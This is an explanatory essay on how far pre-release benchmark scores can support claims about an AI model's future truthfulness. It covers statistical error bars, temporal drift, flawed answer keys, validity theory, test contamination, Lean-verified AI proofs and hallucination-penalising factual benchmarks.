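# What tests before release can establish about an AI model's truthfulness on future events and changing facts

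## What does it take to show that a model will be truthful?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write answers to whatever people type into it. Many people now use such models as a source of facts. Before a company releases a new model, its staff test it on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The company publishes the scores in the launch announcement, and buyers, journalists and regulators use them to judge how far to trust the model. But users ask their questions after release, and some of those questions are about facts that have changed since the tests or events that have not happened yet.

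Suppose that in early December 2026 someone asks a model to prove a lemma (a small theorem used to prove a larger one), to name Indonesia's current finance minister, and to estimate the chance that the US Federal Reserve will cut its interest rate at its March or April 2027 meeting.

When a model writes a proof, a mathematician can check it that afternoon, and if it is correct, it will stay correct. If the model writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that tests every step against the rules of logic) can check it even faster.

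The minister's name is just as easy to check today, but the result can become outdated. Indonesia's president dismissed Finance Minister Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa on September 14, 2026 and promoted the deputy minister, Suahasil Nazara, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia's president replaces finance minister with deputy, official says* (2026). Purbaya had replaced Sri Mulyani Indrawati on September 8, 2025, according to CNA's report under the same headline (2026). So a user who asked for the minister's name in August 2025, August 2026 and late September 2026 should have received three different answers.

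Nobody can check the interest-rate answer yet. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces its tentative meeting schedule for 2027* (2025) puts the relevant decisions on March 17 and April 28. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of whether the model's forecast was good. On December 4 traders were still betting on a rise that month, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week's Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026), so a model might sensibly put a spring cut at 10%. That figure may still have been a good one if the cut comes, because an unlikely outcome can follow a forecast that the evidence fully justified, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. It takes many forecasts to find out whether the things a model puts at 10% happen about one time in ten.

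### The terms

*Truthfulness* here means how often a model's assertions are true or, where it states a probability, how well that probability fits what happens. *Honesty* means whether a model asserts what it itself holds to be true. A model that learned from text ending in the summer of 2026 may honestly name Purbaya as the minister and be wrong. If it holds Purbaya to be the minister but answers "Suahasil", it is right but dishonest. Testers measure truthfulness when they compare answers with a list of correct ones. To learn about honesty, they also need some way of finding out what the model holds to be true.

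*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that things a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is a property of a batch of answers, not of a single answer. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasting tests therefore usually rely on a broader measure, such as the Brier score.

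A benchmark's *answer key* is the set of answers that graders count as correct. The key for the minister question needs a date, and the rate question has no key until the Federal Reserve acts. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain little or nothing. A *stable domain* is a field in which a correct answer stays correct and someone can check it now, such as proved mathematics. In a *changing domain*, either the correct answers or the questions people ask change over time. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases used to test a model and the cases that come up in use, and *temporal drift* is distribution shift caused by the passage of time.

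### What a test score estimates

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the rise of scoring models on unseen questions to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. The agency had researchers work on concrete, shared problems with public training data, then scored their systems on data it had held back. Like an opinion poll, such a *held-out test* uses a sample to estimate the result for the whole group it was drawn from.

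In an idealized test, testers draw *n* questions at random from a pool of every question that users might ask, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and take the average. If the model's accuracy over the whole pool is μ, each randomly drawn question has an expected score of μ, and so does the average. The result of a particular test may be too high or too low, but these errors average to zero over repeated tests, so statisticians call the average an *unbiased* estimate of μ. The model's expected accuracy in the future is also μ if future questions come from the same pool in the same proportions, and the whole argument depends on that condition.

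*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate how much a score varies by chance with the questions drawn. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error of a score *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its score is 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095, and the interval is 90% plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points. If testers repeated the test many times with newly drawn questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain μ, the model's true mean score. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions.

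The formula assumes that the questions are independent of each other, and often they aren't. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times as large as the formula gives. Questions about the world can be related in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 100 governments, with ten questions about each. In the worst case, the model gets all ten right or all ten wrong for each government, so the test contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence and the margin grows from 1.9 points to 5.9.

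The formula also fails when a model gets everything right, because a score of 1 makes the standard error zero and shrinks the interval to a point, even though 20 correct answers out of 20 don't prove a model infallible. *Position* (2025), a paper about error bars on small language-model tests, shows that the usual intervals are badly wrong in such cases and recommends other methods. For a perfect score, an upper limit on the failure rate is easy to calculate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without an error support an upper limit of 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 wrong answers a day from a model that answers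 ten million questions daily. To support a limit of one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error.

All of these figures depend on the pool of questions chosen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this in Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, explains that a single published percentage can measure either of two things. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on exactly these questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar ones. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it has to allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracies are too close to separate. Anyone who cares about a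 model's future answers needs at least its generalized accuracy.

Testing a sample of cases supports conclusions only about the pool from which they were drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for inferring performance on new cases from test results. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the test cases must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution; and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes sufficient. For data that arrive over time, testers can often rely on *stationarity*, roughly the assumption that the statistical pattern stays the same from one period to the next, but that assumption is in doubt in a changing domain. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that nobody can directly test whether the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

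The "plus or minus 1.9 points" around a test score covers sampling error, which is how far the score on a random sample of questions is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. It does not cover shift, which occurs when next year's questions come from a different pool. A larger test would not fix this. A million questions from last year's pool would measure last year's accuracy to within 0.06 points, but would not reduce the uncertainty about next year's accuracy that comes from shift.

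Image recognition shows how large the gap can be. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to rank programs that name the object in a picture. Its test set has roughly 100 images for each of 1,000 categories, enough to keep the sampling margin below half a percentage point. Yet when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test in 2019, following the original method as closely as they could, programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were assembled, rather than to years of tuning programs to the old pictures, partly because the newer and better programs lost less, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. The programs kept their ranking even though their scores fell. Recht and colleagues were trying hard to draw from the same pool of images as the original test, and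 nobody can even attempt that with next year's news.

### Three ways for the future to differ

"Shift" is a loose word, and it helps to split it up, because different kinds do different damage.

People may ask *new questions*. If a model answers 97% of questions about large countries correctly and 62% of those about small ones, and 80% of the test concerns large countries, it scores 90%. If the model then becomes popular in places where 80% of questions concern small countries, its accuracy there is 69%, even though neither the model nor the facts have changed. Testers can correct for this kind of shift fairly well by reweighting the average if they kept separate scores for each group and can find out what users ask. They can't do this for subjects that were missing from the test.

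The correct answer to a question can change after a test is written. On December 3, 2026, Daily Baltic's *Kārlis Purgailis moves from banking to lead Latvia's finances* (2026) introduced the country's new finance minister. A grader using an answer key from September, when Purgailis was still advising the prime minister on the budget, would mark the correct name wrong. If the model's knowledge is as old as the key, the test misses the error, because the model's outdated answer matches the key. Suppose a model is 90% accurate when tested, one answer in ten then changes, and the model keeps giving the answers it learned. If the changes fall evenly on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, its accuracy drops to 81%. In practice the losses will be uneven. Someone who asks about a post that changed hands last month is far more likely to get a wrong name than the average suggests, and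 recent changes are a large part of what people look up.

The model may also be *used in new ways* after release. Testers may have asked it short, separate questions without giving it any tools. Users may give it a search engine, have long conversations with it, or put it inside an automated system that passes on its answers without anyone reading them. Some of these changes help. A model that can search may find that Suahasil replaced Purbaya, however old its training data is. But its truthfulness then also depends on what the search returns and how well the model handles outdated or mistaken pages, which a test without search doesn't measure.

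The three requests from the beginning differ in how exposed they are to these shifts. The lemma is not exposed to new answers, but it is exposed to new questions, because a model that proves textbook lemmas may fail on research-level ones. The question about the finance minister is exposed to all three kinds of shift. The rate forecast has a further difficulty. A model that did well on forecasts about a period of falling rates may have learned habits that suit only such a period, and nobody can find that out until some forecasts about the new period have come due. No calculation on past data can put a limit on these losses without some assumption about how the future will resemble the past.

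### From a score to a claim

Test scores are still useful, but anyone who uses one to support a statement about the future has to supply the missing steps. Researchers have borrowed a method for doing this from psychology, where people have argued for a century about what intelligence tests measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates the *measurement*, which is the number itself, from the *claim*, which is whatever someone asserts because of it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers by members of the same team, reduces the method to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

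How much evidence a claim needs depends largely on whether it is about a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, or a *construct*, which is abstract and can't be measured directly. The team gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is about another criterion, so it needs far less evidence than the claim that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert, which is about a construct.

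Claims about truthfulness form the same ladder. Suppose a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions about officeholders correctly in November. That is a record of what happened. From that record and the sampling conditions, we can infer that the model would have answered about 90% of similar questions correctly that month. The claim that it will answer about 90% of them correctly throughout 2027 also requires evidence about how quickly officeholders change and whether the model will have access to the news. "This is a truthful model" is a claim about a construct, a general trait that should appear in proofs, names and forecasts alike, and 1,000 questions about officeholders test very little of it.

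Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence for such steps into kinds of *validity*. Here is each of the relevant kinds, applied to the three requests:

- *Content validity* is a matter of coverage: a test made up only of ministers from the largest economies leaves out Latvia, and a test made up only of proofs leaves out ministers altogether.
- *Criterion validity* is agreement with a standard that people already accept, as when models with higher scores on the minister test also do better when professional fact-checkers grade their answers to real users.
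- *Predictive validity* is the form of criterion validity in which the standard comes later, so a forecasting test has it if the models that led in December also turn out to have given the better rate forecasts once the Federal Reserve has acted, on this and many similar questions.
- *External validity* is whether a result holds in other settings, which Mukundan and colleagues spell out as other populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows; for the minister question, that includes the week after a cabinet reshuffle.
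- *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the thing it is named after: a model might ace the minister questions merely because its training data are recent, and freshness is a different property from a general tendency to get things right.

Construct validity is the hardest of these to establish. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that psychologists developed the idea for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. One common check is to see which scores move together. If scores on proofs, ministers and forecasts all reflected a single trait of truthfulness, they should rise and fall together across many models and be less closely tied to scores for unrelated abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that when scores do behave this way, testers can predict how a model will do on related tasks that nobody has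 tried yet. Without such a pattern, "truthfulness" is only a label for several separate kinds of accuracy, and a good result on one doesn't show that the model will do well on the others.

Researchers disagree about whether testers need constructs at all. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who hold that a test which reliably predicts what people care about is good enough for that use, even if nobody can agree on what it measures. This position appeals to anyone who just wants to know whether next spring's answers will be right, but it is weak when conditions change, because a correlation that held last year for unknown reasons gives little reason to expect it next year. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that showing a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure requires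 a nomological network, which is an explicit map of how abstract traits relate to each other and to things people can observe. The paper also warns that people hear "reasoning" and assume the whole bundle of abilities that would accompany it in a human being. People could easily make the same mistake with "truthful". A person who is scrupulous about mathematics is often careful about other facts as well, but only data can show whether this is also true of language models.

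Predictive validity is the most direct evidence for claims about the future, but it is often missing. It is also the slowest to collect, because someone has to record the scores, wait, and compare them with later results. Salaudeen and colleagues examined the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, a well-regarded set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They found good support for the narrow claim that a model can answer questions of that type, but no evidence of predictive validity, because nobody had compared GPQA scores with later performance on other specialized exams. They also note that a claim that is valid at one time may stop being valid when the world changes. A developer who says that a model is "90% accurate" has therefore left out the population of questions and the date, both of which a reader needs.

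## What does a high score in mathematics or coding establish?

The date of a test score matters least in mathematics and coding, where correct answers last and testers can check them at once. Testers can also write more questions of the same kind, often by changing the numbers in an old problem. If a test before release can predict anything about use after release, it should do so in these subjects. Calculations in theoretical physics have the same advantages once someone has fixed the theory and the quantity to compute, and some of the best recent evidence about such tests comes from physics.

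### Three ways to check an answer

The simplest check is to compare the model's final answer with an answer key. The grader, which may be a short program or another language model, may mark a correct answer wrong because the key is mistaken, the question leaves out necessary information, or the grader does not recognize the answer when it is written in another form.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens. Physicists, mostly at Yale, reviewed answers marked wrong on six widely used tests. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top, where each ball has weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grading program compared their form and gave no credit.

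In three tests built from existing exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 supposed errors to the test or its grader, and only four to the model. They also corrected three harder tests that experts had written from scratch. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on those tests rose sharply:

| Test | Questions before → after correction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
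| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The increase on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing than the one on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam. For HLE-Physics, the auditors reviewed only questions that the model had got wrong on every attempt, and the corrected test has 86 fewer questions. Removing 86 questions with a score of zero would by itself raise the score from 47% to 82%. The auditors didn't check whether the model had got credit for matching a wrong answer key, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high. For CMT-Benchmark, they kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them.

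Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and its score alone can't distinguish it from a model that makes mistakes. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered such errors in *TheoPhysEval*, for which they collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Once the experts corrected these, all of those answers proved right.

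Having experts recheck every question is expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a cheaper method by Truong and colleagues, who use statistical patterns in the responses to pick out suspicious questions and send only those to experts. Up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

Coding benchmarks usually run the model's program instead of comparing it with a reference answer. A *unit test* gives the program a chosen input and checks the output. Suppose the program must identify leap years, and the tests try 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2028. A program that only checks whether the year divides by four passes all of them, but it is wrong about 2100, which won't be a leap year. Testing 2100 would catch this mistake, but most useful programs have to handle far more inputs than anyone can try, so passing the tests doesn't show that a program has no faults. Unit tests can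 also be too strict and fail a good program, for example by requiring wording in an error message that the task never mentioned.

A formal proof checker can verify a claim for every case at once. In Lean, the checker that OpenAI and Anthropic used for the proofs described below, someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a core program called the kernel confirms that the proof establishes the theorem. But the theorem may not mean what people think it means. The university lecture notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the example of a theorem named "primes_are_odd", which is supposed to show that every prime number above 2 is odd. The code adds a condition that the number equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers, and Lean accepts a valid proof that would mislead anyone who read only the theorem's name.

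*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, also puts the main risk in the coding of the theorem rather than in bugs in Lean. The post links to a paper in which Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argue that a Lean formalization doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Such a mismatch would mean that Lean hasn't checked the proof people read. The theorem would still be proven if the Lean file states it correctly, because a theorem needs only one valid proof.

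### Checking an answer or trusting a model

A proof checker certifies an individual proof, so nobody needs to trust the model that produced it. If a model finds a valid proof of a lemma on only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 300 of them all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 attempts will produce a checked proof about 95% of the time. The model's unreliability wastes computing time but doesn't make the checked proof any less valid.

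A benchmark score estimates how often a model is right over a pool of questions, but it doesn't show which individual answers are right. If a model gets 98% of calculations right and an engineer relies on 50 of them in one design, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, again assuming independent errors.

Even with unit tests, the user still has to trust the model to some extent. Suppose every correct program passes a set of tests, but so do 5% of faulty ones. If a model writes 10,000 programs and only 1% are correct, 100 correct programs and 495 faulty ones pass, so only 17% of the passing programs are correct. If 90% of the model's programs are correct, more than 99% of those that pass are correct. It is therefore risky to have a weak model keep trying until its program passes when the tests let some faulty programs through.

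In October 2026 AI models produced some proofs that people could accept without trusting the model. One concerned *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a collection of on/off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Computer scientists widely believed it. OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it.

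Both companies' papers give algorithms in which the exponent is at most a constant times *n* × log log *n*/√(log *n*). The fraction log log *n*/√(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so for large enough *n* the exponent falls below *cn*, however small *c* is, which contradicts the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 6/8 when *n* is 2⁶⁴. The theorem concerns the limit, and it doesn't show that anyone can now solve everyday 3-SAT problems faster.

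An internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and the page that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Neither fact counts against the result, because the proof also exists in Lean. But people do have to read the statement that Lean checked. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes notes in which Anthropic acknowledges that no machine checks whether the Lean file matches the paper, and explains that the file is short so that a reader can check this. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

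OpenAI's Lean theorem differs slightly from its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. The resulting fraction still goes to zero, so the Lean proof refutes the hypothesis, but it doesn't cover the faster running time in the paper. The Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers count them on a model of an ordinary computer. On November 6 Carlos Toledo, who had been replicating the work independently, reported further checks that connect the two ways of counting for both companies' proofs.

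OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar limit. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one, so one exception disproves it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one exception. OpenAI's six papers also state that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean proof doesn't establish.

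How much people need to read depends more on the statement than on the proof. Machines wrote most of the roughly 13 million lines in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and no one is going to read them all. But the theorem fits on one line: there are no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Statements about running time are harder to check because they depend on a definition of a computer and of a step. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a few simple operations on strings of bits. A mathematician would take for granted that a computer can do them quickly, but proving this in Lean is very complicated.

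These proofs don't show how often the models fail, because a company can publish the theorems its model proved and leave out the problems it couldn't solve. To calculate a success rate, people need to know how many problems the model tried and how the company chose them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of results on October 6, OpenAI said that it was also publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, and that the average result had used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

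### Where stability ends

A proved theorem stays proved, but people also ask about the state of mathematical knowledge, which changes. A test written in September 2026 might have asked whether a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is likely to exist, with "no" as the reference answer. A model that learned from the same textbooks as the test writers would have been marked correct for giving the same wrong answer.

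Results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis need more care. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several. One is that, if the hypothesis is true, the time needed to find the largest group of people in a network who all know each other must grow exponentially with the number of people. That conditional theorem is still correct. But a model that drops the "if" and asserts the conclusion no longer has a justification for it, although the conclusion may turn out to be true for some other reason. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or something stronger, so training data contain many statements of this kind.

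Specialists can't reliably tell which questions will stay open. In October, AI also settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximately best solutions to certain problems. In the October 18 post on the Computational Complexity blog, the author recalls thinking in January that a proof was 10 to 20 years away. The answer to a mathematical question that uses words such as "open", "best known" or "widely believed" therefore depends on when it is asked, just like the answer to a question about the current finance minister.

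Code ages differently. A program written for one version of a library (a collection of ready-made code) may stop working when the library changes. Files of formal proofs can also stop running this way, even though the theorems are still true. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that theorems written for one version of Lean could break in the next, so volunteers had to keep updating the collections until Lean's development settled down.

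Security knowledge changes as well. Programmers once used SHA-1 fingerprints to detect whether someone had tampered with a file. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. A program that relies on SHA-1 for this can still pass every unit test from 2010, but a reviewer should now reject it. For these reasons a coding score can become outdated in a way that a score on proved mathematics should not.

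### Keeping test questions out of the training data

A score predicts how a model will do on new problems only if the test problems were new to the model. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A contaminated model may recall answers it couldn't have worked out, which makes its score too high. Outsiders can rarely determine whether this has happened because developers seldom publish their training data. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 critics suggested Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on test data, and that Meta disputed this.

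One remedy is to write a new version of an old test, with questions meant to match the originals in kind and difficulty, and compare the scores. If a model gets 95% on 1,000 old questions and 85% on 1,000 new ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the new questions may be harder, which is roughly what Recht and colleagues concluded about their rebuilt ImageNet test. Testers can check for this by giving both tests to people, or to models whose training ended before the old test came out. If their scores fall just as much, contamination is probably not the reason for the gap.

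Testers can also use problems that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as those from a recent competition. These problems need constant replacement because each set will be in the training data of later models. A third option is to keep the questions or answers private, which protects the test for longer but makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find. Ansari and colleagues, who audited CritPt, did not have its official solutions and had to derive their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these solutions on 56 of the 70 problems, before the auditors changed any of the questions. A testing company had reported 32.3% for all 70. The auditors attribute most of that gap to differences in evaluation. Stanford HAI describes a proposal to combine supervised testing on regularly refreshed questions with a delay before the results are released.

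Chandra and colleagues used several of these ideas in TheoPhysEval. They asked contributors for problems whose solutions nobody could look up, and told them not to publish the solutions soon. Many contributors took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer applied. One problem adapts a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. With web search, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas and got the answer wrong. They might have received full marks on the original problem.

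The researchers also ran every model with web search turned off. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46 out of 50, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both times. GLM's score rose from 21 to 26, largely because with web access it had made a sign error that spread through a group of linked problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. This isn't contamination in itself, since a physicist who remembers a formula and applies it correctly to a new problem has still solved the problem.

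Even with web access turned off, a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues couldn't rule out that answers had leaked. The problems are now public, so a high score from a model trained next year will be weaker evidence than Astra's.

### The claims that a sound score supports

Astra's score of 49 out of 50 supports a fairly strong claim about its accuracy on similar calculations, meaning problems from current research that experts can solve by known methods and that each have a single answer that can't easily be guessed. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, an exact 95% confidence interval for Astra's accuracy would run from about 89% to just under 100%. But the organizers invited physicists they knew and ran each model only once in each condition, so the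 real uncertainty is larger. Correct answers to these problems will stay correct, so the claim should hold about as well next year as it does now if OpenAI keeps the model and its tools the same and physicists keep asking similar questions.

A physicist who relies on Astra's next calculation still has to check it. The score is also weak evidence that Astra can do research on its own. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a research project, after someone has built a theory and worked out which question to answer with it. In their experience, current models are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. And a model could get all 50 problems right without knowing who Indonesia's finance minister is, or that the minister had changed.

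## Does skill in mathematics and coding predict factual accuracy?

A model may be able to prove a lemma it has never seen, because the proof follows from definitions and rules it has learned. It can't work out the name of Latvia's finance minister that way, so it must either have learned the name in training or look it up. A model can also check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, whereas a wrong name can look just as plausible as the right one. To be truthful about facts, a model therefore needs a large store of them and some way of detecting when one is missing. If it doesn't detect the gap and answers anyway, developers call the false answer a *hallucination*.

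*Abstention*, or declining to answer, matters because we can't expect a model to know everything. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a result by Kalai and Vempala that puts a lower limit on how often calibrated language models hallucinate about certain classes of facts. Roughly, these are arbitrary facts that follow no pattern a model could learn, such as a stranger's birthday.

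Reasoning helps models recall facts to some extent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that the same models can retrieve more facts with reasoning switched on than with it off. But models don't seem to reason about facts as well as about mathematics. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1% and 1.3% on two tests. The same words did not improve the models' mathematics scores, probably because the models had already learned to reason well about mathematics.

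Training can also make stored facts easier for a model to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for correct recall raised its score on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, from 30% to 46%. Its score on SimpleQA, a much harder set, did not improve (5.4% before, 4.7% after), most likely because the model had never learned most of those answers.

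### How AA-Omniscience scores knowledge and abstention

Most factual tests report only the share of correct answers, so a model can only gain by guessing when it is unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the benchmark from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

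An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. One example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The models answer without a search engine or other tools, under instructions that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

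If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four categories, the two main measures are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or partial answer earns nothing. The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

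Suppose a model gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and abstains on 9%. Its index is 79 − 12 = 67. Its hallucination rate is 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%, because it answered 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right, instead of abstaining. Its truthfulness on this test is the share of its answers that are right, which is 79/(79 + 12), or about 87%, so about 13% of its answers are false.

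The hallucination rate can rise as a model improves. If the model learned more and got 90% of questions right, got 7% wrong and abstained on 3%, it would make fewer false statements, but its hallucination rate would be 70%.

The penalty for a wrong answer determines when a model should guess. If a model has a probability *q* of being right and loses *k* points for a wrong answer, answering gains it *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%. A hospital that wanted answers only when the model was at least 90% sure would need a penalty of nine points. The right penalty depends on the use, and changing it may change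 which model ranks first.

A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025. They acknowledge this oddity.

### The gap in November 2025 and now

Only three models scored above zero in that first round. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it got only 36% of the questions right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right, but its hallucination rate was 81%. This means it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, giving it an index of about −10.

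Jackson and colleagues compared the index with their company's measure of general capability, which at the time combined ten tests of subjects including competition mathematics, coding and science. They concluded that general capability did not reliably predict either factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and the larger GPT-OSS model did well on the general measure and poorly on the index. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, did the reverse.

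These examples show that skill in mathematics and coding doesn't guarantee factual accuracy, but they don't show how often the two diverge. The benchmark's design may also have exaggerated the gap. Its makers tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, and dropping questions that strong models can answer removes some of the evidence that strong models know more.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On the live page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The worked example used these figures, so the model's hallucination rate is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. The questions have changed, so the scores are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the questions that had become too easy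 and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added others, bringing the total to 3,000. But most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

The best models now answer far more questions correctly, but the models with the most correct answers still aren't the ones that guess least. Artificial Analysis lists two of Google's Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. At that rate, a model answered at most about four questions in 100 wrongly, compared with 12 for Fable. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the leading ones, is third at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if that is most of the test.

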